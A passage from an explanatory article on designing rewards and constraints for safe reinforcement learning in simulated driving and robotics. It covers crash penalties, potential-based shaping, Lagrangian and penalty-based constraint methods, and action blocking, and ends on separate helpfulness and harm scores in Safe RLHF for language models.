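| 0.75 | With style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 0.75 | With risk as well | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 71% |
| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% | 43% |
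| 1.0 | With style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 52% |
| 1.0 | With risk as well | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 63% |

Adding the risk term reduced collisions and increased progress at every density. The study's abstract reports an average fall in collisions of 21%, which matches the percentage-point difference from the stronger baseline. Relative to that baseline, collisions fell by about 42%.

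Departures from the road rose by about 10 percentage points, cancelling nearly half of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. But a car that leaves the road to avoid other vehicles may still have an accident, so the success rate, which rose by 12 points on average, measures the improvement better.

A car that collides in one of every five crossings, even in the lightest traffic, is still far from safe. The experiment also doesn't show whether this elaborate risk field works better than a simple headway penalty or a larger crash penalty, because the baselines included neither.

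### A larger collision penalty or a potential field?

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* compares a danger term with larger crash penalties. A simulated robot arm has to reach a goal past two pillars. The arm doesn't receive the pillars' position or size as input, so it can learn about them only through its reward. The pillars stand in roughly the same place in every episode, drifting by up to 15 millimetres. Their radius is 30 millimetres during training and up to 55 millimetres in testing.

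The original reward includes a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar and a small cost for each step taken. Every path outside the pillars is equally good as far as the collision penalty is concerned, so the step cost favours the shortest, which passes close to the surface. The potential field adds a penalty within 80 millimetres of a pillar:

field penalty per step = 1.5 × ((80 − clearance in mm) / 80)²

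This is 1.5 points at the surface, 1.15 at 10 millimetres and 0.24 at 48 millimetres. In the table, a safe success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar, and clearance is the smallest distance from a pillar's surface at the training radius, averaged over training runs.

| Collision penalty per step | Training runs | Clearance | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | 40 mm pillars | 55 mm pillars |
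|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 with the field | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the penalty to 5 made almost no difference. A penalty of 10 widened the clearance in some runs, but only two of the ten runs kept a safe success rate of at least 50% with the largest pillars. All 30 runs with the field did. The field also gave better results with two other learning algorithms. When the reward had no field and the penalty was 0.2, giving the arm the pillars' positions and sizes as input didn't help, and it still hit the largest pillars in 83% of episodes.

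The study cautions that it tested only two larger penalties, so it can't rule out that a still larger one would come close to the field's clearance, though a very large penalty might outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. The structure of the reward suggests that a larger penalty would change the best policy little. A path 15 millimetres outside a pillar's usual surface avoids the pillar wherever it drifts, so once the penalty is large enough to make the arm keep that distance, increasing it further gives the arm no reason to go wider. Random movements during training could still push the arm further out.

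Collisions in this task don't end the episode, and the arm can pass through a pillar. In preliminary runs where a collision did end the episode, the arm without the field collided every time during training, so the comparison would have measured a failure to learn. The results may therefore not carry over to tasks in which a crash ends the episode.

The field made the path about 19% longer, and the arm failed to reach the goal in 5.7% of episodes at the training radius. Doubling the field's weight raised clearance to 68 millimetres and almost eliminated collisions, but three of ten runs never learned to reach the goal. With half the weight, clearance fell to 25 millimetres, and the arm hit the largest pillars in 43% of episodes. The arm also learns a fixed clearance in training, so it doesn't move further away from a larger pillar.

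### When the guidance replaces the goal

A crash penalty that increases with severity measures an outcome people care about. Most penalties for danger are reward shaping, because they encourage a way of driving that usually leads to good outcomes. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of 19 publications used shaping. The behaviours rewarded in those 13 included keeping away from other vehicles, staying near the lane centre, overtaking and steering straight.

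Each of these penalties can discourage good driving in some situations. If the headway penalty in the merging example counted only the gap to the vehicle in front, the car could improve its score by braking as soon as it had merged, which would alarm the driver behind.

Arguably, every term in a reward has this problem. A penalty for using fuel, for example, discourages a car from accelerating even when that would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that people pay for fuel, so with correct weights the best trade-off between fuel and crashes is also the best outcome overall. A car that gives up safety or time to stay nearer the lane centre, however, may gain nothing that anyone wants.

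The loss can be hard to notice, because shaping may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. Of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy. Only two acknowledged using it. One of them, a 2018 study of a racing game, reported that its cars didn't take the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

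Some danger terms measure actual harm. A near miss that frightens a passenger leaves them worse off even if nothing touches the car, and the designer can include that fright in the true reward with an appropriate weight. A headway penalty meant only to teach the car to avoid crashes needs a different justification.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that indicates how promising it is. At every step, the agent receives the extra reward

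F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back, so it can't collect points by driving in circles. For an episode of three steps from state s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so after N steps the shaping has changed the return by γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because the episode has already started there. If the final state's potential is zero, the shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. This also holds when the traffic moves at random, because the potentials cancel in every possible episode.

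*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can make an agent prefer a worse ending if the final potential isn't zero. In one example, an agent can choose between an ending worth 100 points with a potential of 10 and an ending worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. Shaping makes the endings worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, where γ is the discount factor, leaving out the starting potential that both share. The agent therefore prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1, which includes every discount factor in common use.

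Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before each ending can also have different potentials. Instead, the potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Suppose the designer in the merging example turns the headway penalty into a potential of −3 for being in the close gap and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the car loses 3 points when it enters the gap and gets them back when it completes the merge, so the close merge returns 9 again, more than the wide one. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the car never gets the points back, and the close merge returns 6, as it did with the ordinary penalty.

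Potential-based shaping can therefore give the car an earlier signal of danger, but it can't make the best policy leave a larger gap. A designer who wants wider gaps than the original reward favours has to change what the reward measures. The robot arm's potential field is designed to do this. It penalises the arm for being near a pillar and never offsets that penalty later, so despite its name it isn't potential-based shaping.

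### Counting the same harm twice

A designer who adds several safety terms may penalise the same harm more than once. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Dropping either penalty would leave something out, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair-cost penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs, then removing the repairs because the repair-cost penalty already covers them.

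Danger terms overlap in the same way. Short headways are risky and can also make passengers uncomfortable, so some researchers include headway in their comfort term. Abouelazm and colleagues left it out in 2025 because their risk term already covered it.

A danger penalty can overlap with the collision penalty in a less obvious way, by counting the same crash risk twice. If a close merge has a 0.1% risk of a crash and the collision penalty K is 1,000 points, that penalty already lowers the merge's expected return by 1 point. Adding a 1-point danger penalty for the same risk will make the car treat the merge roughly as if K were 2,000.

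This doesn't matter if the designer wanted a larger K, or if the simulator leaves out some of the danger. Simulated drivers may brake more reliably than real ones, just as the pillars in training were smaller than some of those in testing. The danger penalty then accounts for crashes that would happen on real roads but don't happen in the simulator. With K = 1,000, the 3-point penalty for a half-second headway is equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of extra crash risk, which the designer can compare with what is known about real merges.

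## Setting a limit on harm instead of a fixed weight

With all the penalties described so far, the designer picks a weight and finds out afterwards how often the car crashes. The designer can also start from the crash rate. In the constrained formulation, the designer sets a cost limit, d, and asks for the best policy that respects it:

maximise expected task return, subject to expected harm ≤ d

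The task return leaves out the collision penalty, as in the weight sweep. If each crash counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is the crash probability, so with d = 0.001 the car may crash in at most one trip in a thousand.

Unlike K, this limit can be converted into a crash rate and compared with accident statistics. If a merge covers 300 metres, a limit of 0.1% allows about one crash every 300 km. That is much worse than the estimate for the drunk teenager in Knox and colleagues' audit, which was about one crash every 2,000 km.

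### Three updates of the penalty weight

Algorithms usually solve this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty. They combine the task return and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = expected task return − λ × (expected harm − d)

The weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ to the harm it has measured:

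new λ = λ + η × (expected harm − d), or 0 if the result is negative

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it.

For any given λ, the term λ × d is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Removing it leaves the task return minus λ × P(crash), which is the original merging reward with K = λ. The multiplier is therefore a collision penalty whose size the algorithm finds automatically.

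Suppose the car can judge the crash risk of each early gap, and these risks are spread evenly between 0 and 10%. A safe patient merge is always available. As before, the best policy takes the early gap if its risk is below 1 / (9.5 + λ). With λ = 20 that threshold is 3.39%, so the car takes about a third of the early gaps, at an average risk of 1.7%, and crashes in 0.575% of its trips. The table shows three updates with a limit of 0.1% and a step size of 10,000. The step size has to be large because crash rates are so small.

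| Update | λ before | Riskiest gap the car takes | Crash rate | Change in λ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.39% | 0.575% | +47.5 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 1.30% | 0.084% | −1.6 | 65.9 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 1.33% | 0.088% | −1.2 | 64.7 |

Further updates bring λ to 61.2, where the car rejects any early gap with a risk above 1.41% and crashes in 0.1% of its trips. A designer who set K = 61.2 at the start would get the same policy, but would need to know how risky the gaps are to choose that number. For a limit of 0.01%, λ would settle at 214. If the traffic became more dangerous, the crash rate would rise under a fixed K, while an algorithm that kept updating λ would raise the penalty.

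### When a fixed weight gives the same answer

The multiplier has to move because nobody knows its final value in advance. A fixed weight can do the same job if it applies only to harm above the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, a set of algorithms for safe driving, base one of their methods on the exact penalty theorem, which compares two problems:

minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i

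minimise f(x) + κ × (sum of max{0, gᵢ(x)})

According to the theorem, both problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier of the constrained problem. In the merging example, f is the negative of the task return, and the only g is the crash rate minus 0.1%. The optimal multiplier is 61.2, so the best policy still crashes in 0.1% of trips with any larger κ.

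An ordinary collision penalty K, by contrast, applies to every crash. At K = 1,000, the car would refuse any early gap with a risk above about 0.1% and would crash far less often than the limit allows. Raising κ from 62 to 1,000 doesn't change which gaps the car takes, because κ penalises only harm above the limit.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem without conditions on f and g. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives a version that assumes Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to stay strictly inside the limit. The merging car meets this condition when the limit is above zero, because it can always merge patiently without crashing. If the limit is zero, the condition fails, because no policy can have a crash rate below zero. As with K, no finite weight is then large enough to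 rule out every risky gap.

A κ strictly above the optimal multiplier is also safer. In the dense traffic described earlier, where every merge has a 2% crash risk, a limit of 0.1% lets the car merge on 5% of its trips. The optimal multiplier is 940.5, the penalty at which merging and waiting score equally. If κ is exactly 940.5, merging on every trip scores as well as merging on 5% of them, even though its crash risk is twenty times the limit. With any larger κ, merging on 5% of trips scores higher.

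The designer does not know the optimal multiplier and so still has to choose κ by trial and error, though any sufficiently large value will do. Zhang and colleagues used 5 in their experiments and suggest searching among larger values. When κ was too small, harm sometimes did not fall, but once κ was large enough, the learning curves were almost identical.

They compared five methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with twice the usual traffic density. A step counted as unsafe if the car hit something or was off the road. The table gives averages over five training runs with 95% confidence intervals.

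| Method | How it limits harm | Success | Unsafe steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | One adjustable multiplier | 74% ± 5 | 9.2 ± 4.9 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | A network that sets a multiplier for each state | 68% ± 4 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | A fixed weight of 5 on harm above the limit | 73% ± 5 | 4.3 ± 0.7 |
| Safety Layer | Moves each action to the nearest one predicted to be safe | 73% ± 5 | 12.9 ± 1.1 |
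| Recovery RL | A second policy takes over when predicted risk is high | 78% ± 6 | 14.2 ± 1.9 |

The fixed weight did about as well as the adjustable multiplier on success, and its harm varied much less between runs. But the constrained methods probably all exceeded their limit of 0.1 on discounted harm. Even if the 4.3 unsafe steps were spread evenly over a full episode of 1,000 steps, discounting at 0.99 would reduce them only to about 0.43. The theorem describes exact solutions, which a neural network may not reach.

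### Oscillation, averages and crashes during training

A multiplier can also oscillate, as in the dense traffic. At λ = 940, the best policy merges on every trip and crashes in 2% of them. With a step size of 10,000, the next update raises λ by 190, to 1,130. The best policy now waits on every trip, so there are no crashes and λ falls by 10 per update. After 19 updates, λ is back at 940 and the car starts merging again.

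Over the whole cycle, the crash rate averages exactly 0.1%, but none of the policies in it has that rate. Depending on when training stops, the designer gets a car that never merges or one that crashes on 2% of trips. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects that the usual guarantee for Lagrangian methods covers an average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large language model isn't practical.

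Smaller steps make the swings smaller. Zhang and colleagues set the multiplier's learning rate to a thirtieth of the policy's, and found that raising it could degrade performance dramatically. But a multiplier that changes slowly takes longer to recover from a bad value. If the first example starts at λ = 0, the car takes every early gap and crashes in 5% of its trips. One update then raises λ to 490, and λ needs more than 40 further updates to fall to 100. During those updates, the car passes up many gaps that the limit would allow.

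The crashes at λ = 0 also illustrate a more basic problem. The algorithm raises the penalty only after it has measured too much harm, so the limit is a target for the end of training and doesn't prevent harm before then. Harm during training hardly matters in a simulator, but it would on a public road. Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve the problem either, as the robots that Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained under such a limit often hit hazards.

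The measurements are also noisy, because crashes are rare when the car is near the limit. If the algorithm runs 1,000 episodes per update, a car with a crash rate of exactly 0.1% crashes once per update on average. In about 37% of updates it doesn't crash at all, and λ falls by 10. In about 8% it crashes three or more times, and λ rises by at least 20 even though the car's true crash rate meets the limit. A constraint therefore doesn't remove the sampling problem that makes large penalties hard to learn from.

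A limit on expected harm also lets safe trips compensate for dangerous ones. Suppose 90% of trips are in light traffic, where the car never crashes, and the rest are in dense traffic. An overall limit of 0.1% then permits a crash rate of 1% in dense traffic. The designer could set a separate limit for each kind of traffic. Feasible Actor-Critic extends this idea by limiting the expected future harm from each state where the limit is achievable, which requires a multiplier for each of these states. It had the fewest unsafe steps in the MetaDrive comparison, but also the lowest success rate. Zhang and colleagues report that its multiplier network was especially prone to instability.

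### Penalising before the limit is reached

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, start charging for harm while the policy is still within the limit. Their method, PCPO, uses a barrier, a penalty that gets steeper as the policy approaches the limit. If the margin is d minus the expected harm, the barrier has the same effect as a multiplier of

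1 / (τ × margin), up to a maximum of τ

The designer chooses the constant τ. In the merging example with d = 0.1% and τ = 100, the barrier acts like the following collision penalties.

| Crash rate | Margin | Equivalent collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 points | 10 |
| 0.05% | 0.05 points | 20 |
| 0.08% | 0.02 points | 50 |
| 0.09% or more | 0.01 points or less | 100 |

The margins are in percentage points. The penalty responds immediately to a change in the crash rate, rather than building up over several updates. With the same mix of gaps as before, the best policy has a crash rate of about 0.085%, slightly below the limit. Staying below the limit reduces the expected task return by less than 0.01 points. A larger τ brings the policy closer to the limit but makes the penalty rise more abruptly.

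Yang and colleagues contrast this with the Lagrangian method, which they say applies no penalty while harm stays within the limit. That is true of the fixed weight κ, but a multiplier can remain positive after harm falls below the limit, as it did at 67.5 in the three updates above. Their other criticism, that the multiplier reacts late, is more convincing.

Four simulated robots learned to walk or run, with speeding counted as harm. Each robot's limit was half the harm it caused when trained without a limit. The table compares PCPO with a standard Lagrangian algorithm over six runs and gives 95% confidence intervals for harm.

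| Robot | Limit | Return, Lagrangian | Harm, Lagrangian | Return, PCPO | Harm, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 | 259.8 ± 40.1 | 1,342 | 239.5 ± 3.3 |
| Walker | 333 | 2,786 | 295.8 ± 61.1 | 3,573 | 313.3 ± 18.0 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 | 466.6 ± 109.8 | 3,752 | 448.5 ± 8.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 450 | 3,303 | 515.3 ± 294.2 | 3,747 | 431.8 ± 15.9 |

PCPO's average harm was below the limit for all four robots, while the Lagrangian algorithm's average exceeded it for three. The difference is even clearer in the intervals. Under the Lagrangian algorithm, harm for the half-cheetah varied so much that the average does not reliably predict the harm in any single run.

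Another penalty method in the same comparison, exterior penalty policy optimization, also kept its average harm below all four limits, so a barrier isn't the only way to meet them. It earned lower returns than PCPO, but PCPO also gives the robot an extra reward for reducing harm near the limit, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier. The limits were loose, at 465 for the ant and 450 for the half-cheetah. Hazra and colleagues used 25 for both in the same family of tasks.

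Hazra and colleagues' own method gives the agent a bonus for staying inside the limit. The bonus shrinks as the policy approaches the limit and becomes a penalty beyond it. They cap the bonus because an agent that could keep earning more by avoiding harm might never attempt its task. In their example, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water, but a robot with too much incentive to stay dry keeps so far from the water that it never reaches the rock.

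The size of the cap is another weight to tune. For the half-cheetah and a humanoid, a cap of 0.5 kept harm within the limit with a reasonable return. With a cap of 0.1, the robots earned higher returns but often exceeded the limit. Hazra and colleagues apply the exact penalty theorem to this method too, but the bonus undermines the equivalence because, if κ is above the optimal multiplier, the agent gains by staying somewhat below the limit, as the car did with the barrier.

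### Rules outside the reward

All these methods still rely on learning to keep the car safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a penalty large enough to prevent rare accidents makes the return too noisy to learn from. They split the policy into a learned part, which decides what the car should try to do, and a planner with fixed rules, which decides how it moves.

The learned part outputs "Desires", which consist of a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label marking each nearby vehicle as one to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of. The planner turns the Desires into costs and looks for the lowest-cost path over the next second, in ten steps. For example, if the label is "give way", a path has a higher cost unless the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle.

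The planner can trade these costs against one another, but its safety rules are fixed. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same time. If the learned part chooses a gap that is too small, the planner won't enter it, however much reward a quick merge would earn. The reward then only has to cover comfort and strategy.

The rules are only as reliable as the predictions they depend on. A one-second plan can also avoid collisions during that second but make a later crash unavoidable, because a car travelling at 25 metres per second may need five seconds to stop. The planner would have to check that the car can still stop or get out of the way after the planned second. The same researchers proposed safe following distances for this purpose in 2017. They used the split in the double merge described earlier, but reported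 no collision rates.

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of blocking risky actions. Its simulated car turns left at an intersection without traffic lights, where it may meet another car, a pedestrian or both. The car can brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate.

Before any learning takes place, a program uses a model of the traffic to calculate how safe each action is in each state. It repeats the following update until the numbers stop changing:

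P(state, action) = average over next states of the highest P available there

P is 1 once the car has completed its turn and 0 after a collision. Before either happens, P is the probability that the car will complete the turn without a collision if it takes a given action now and drives as safely as possible afterwards. The car may use only actions for which this probability is above 0.9999. If no action qualifies, it takes the safest one. A standard learning algorithm then chooses among the permitted actions, both during and after training.

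For the scenario with both a car and a pedestrian, Bouton and colleagues calculated the permitted actions for each separately and allowed only the actions permitted for both. They tested every policy in 10,000 simulations.

| Other road users | Policy | Collisions | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Hand-written rules | 0.05% | 41.8 |
| Pedestrian | Ordinary learning | 0.63% | 22.7 |
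| Pedestrian | Learning with blocked actions | 0 | 17.2 |
| Car | Hand-written rules | 2.18% | 26.6 |
| Car | Ordinary learning | 0.20% | 14.8 |
| Car | Learning with blocked actions | 0 | 22.4 |
| Both | Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Both | Ordinary learning | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Both | Learning with blocked actions | 0 | 28.5 |

When both road users were present, blocking eliminated collisions but made the turn about 28% slower. When only a pedestrian was present, blocking made the car both safer and faster, so ordinary learning had not found the best policy there. A car that chose randomly among the permitted actions also avoided crashes, though it took about 87 steps when both road users were present. Blocking therefore protected the car even early in training, before it had learned anything.

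Bouton and colleagues then varied the penalties for collisions and for each step, and plotted collision rate against time for both kinds of learner. Blocking gave them combinations of safety and speed that they couldn't reach by adjusting the ordinary learner's weights. When they raised the ordinary learner's collision penalty to 5, with a reward of 1 for finishing, the car never left its starting position. The learner seems to have failed to find a better policy. Even ignoring step costs, which would only make waiting worse, crossing beats staying put at any crash risk below the indifference point of 1/6, and the ordinary learner had kept the risk below 1% with another setting.

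The 0.9999 threshold is less strict than it looks because it applies to each decision separately and assumes that the car takes no further risks. A car that used the whole 0.01% allowance at each of 28 steps could have a crash risk of nearly 0.3% per turn. The tests suggest that this didn't happen, since 10,000 trips without a collision make a rate above 0.03% unlikely. They can't confirm a rate of 0.01%, because a car with that rate would still have a 37% chance of completing all 10,000 trips without a collision.

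### When the model of danger is wrong

The program that blocked actions used the same traffic model as the simulator, so the tests don't show what happens when real drivers behave differently from the model. Bouton and colleagues stress that the model has to be conservative for the result to hold on real roads. They also assumed that the car knows which route every other car will take, though a driver on a ramp often has to guess.

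A conservative model can block actions that are within the limit. Suppose the merging car may take only gaps with a crash risk below 0.1%, and the model overstates every risk tenfold. The car then refuses a gap with a true risk of 0.02%, because the model puts it at 0.2%. In the dense traffic, where every merge has a 2% risk, the car would never leave the ramp even with a perfect model. Bouton and colleagues criticise earlier blocking methods because absolute rules can rule out every action when traffic is very uncertain. Their probability threshold is meant to allow some risk, but the designer has to decide how much, as with d.

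Blocking unsafe actions can be unreliable when the model of danger is learned rather than written by hand. Safety Layer and Recovery RL both depend on learned predictions of harm, and they had the most unsafe steps in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. On an easier task, keeping a car below 1.5 metres per second, they broke the limit on about 76 and 187 steps per episode, compared with 5 to 8 for the three constrained methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute Safety Layer's result to its crude one-step predictions, and Recovery RL's probably to errors in its risk estimates.

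### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Language models present a similar trade-off, because a model that refuses every question is harmless but useless. Developers often train these models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that this network scores highly. If people weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgement, the weight they give to each remains implicit.

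*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scored helpfulness and harm separately. Crowdworkers ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. From these data, one network learned a helpfulness score and another learned a harm score, which was positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Training then maximised the language model's expected helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm, using a multiplier that rose and fell as in the merging example.

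Dai and colleagues trained a model based on the small Alpaca-7B, and after three rounds human evaluators judged it significantly more helpful and more harmless than before. They also compared the adjustable multiplier with fixed weights (an ordinary weighted sum, which they call reward shaping) and concluded that the multiplier balanced the two aims better. They argue that a fixed ratio can overemphasise one aim as the model changes, whereas the multiplier responds to the harm the model is currently causing.

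The original goal was for every response to be harmless, but this was too hard to enforce, so the limit applies to the average harm score instead. An acceptable average can still include a seriously harmful response. If nine responses have a harm score of −2 and one has a score of +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero.

Later work keeps the separate scores but changes how the limit works. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier to keep it positive, and divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the updates too large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a constraint that should hold with high probability, to address the lack of a formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit.

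Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed weight on harm above the limit. They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R_max / ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. If rewards can be negative, the weight has to be twice as large, because the rewards of two policies can then differ by up to 2 × R_max. This rule doesn't require the optimal multiplier, but it can require very large weights. In the merging example, it gives a weight of about 200,000 for an allowed excess of 0.01 percentage points, although any weight above 61.2 is enough to prevent any excess. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate weight in practice, so their bound may not cover the model they trained. Their limit still applies to average harm, not to each response.

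Pandit and colleagues found problems with the harm score itself, which no choice of weight would fix. Dai and colleagues' network learns partly from comparisons, so when both responses in a pair are harmless, training still raises the harm score of the slightly worse one, sometimes into the unsafe range. Pandit and colleagues trained their network on safe and unsafe labels. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith or waiting. Dai and colleagues' network scores this response as unsafe, while Pandit and colleagues' network scores it as safe. Human evaluators preferred the responses of Pandit and colleagues' language model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Since Pandit and colleagues changed the harm score and the penalty together, that figure doesn't show how much the fixed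 weight contributed.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against harm while the language model is generating a response, instead of during training. The model itself stays unchanged, so a developer can adjust the balance without retraining it.
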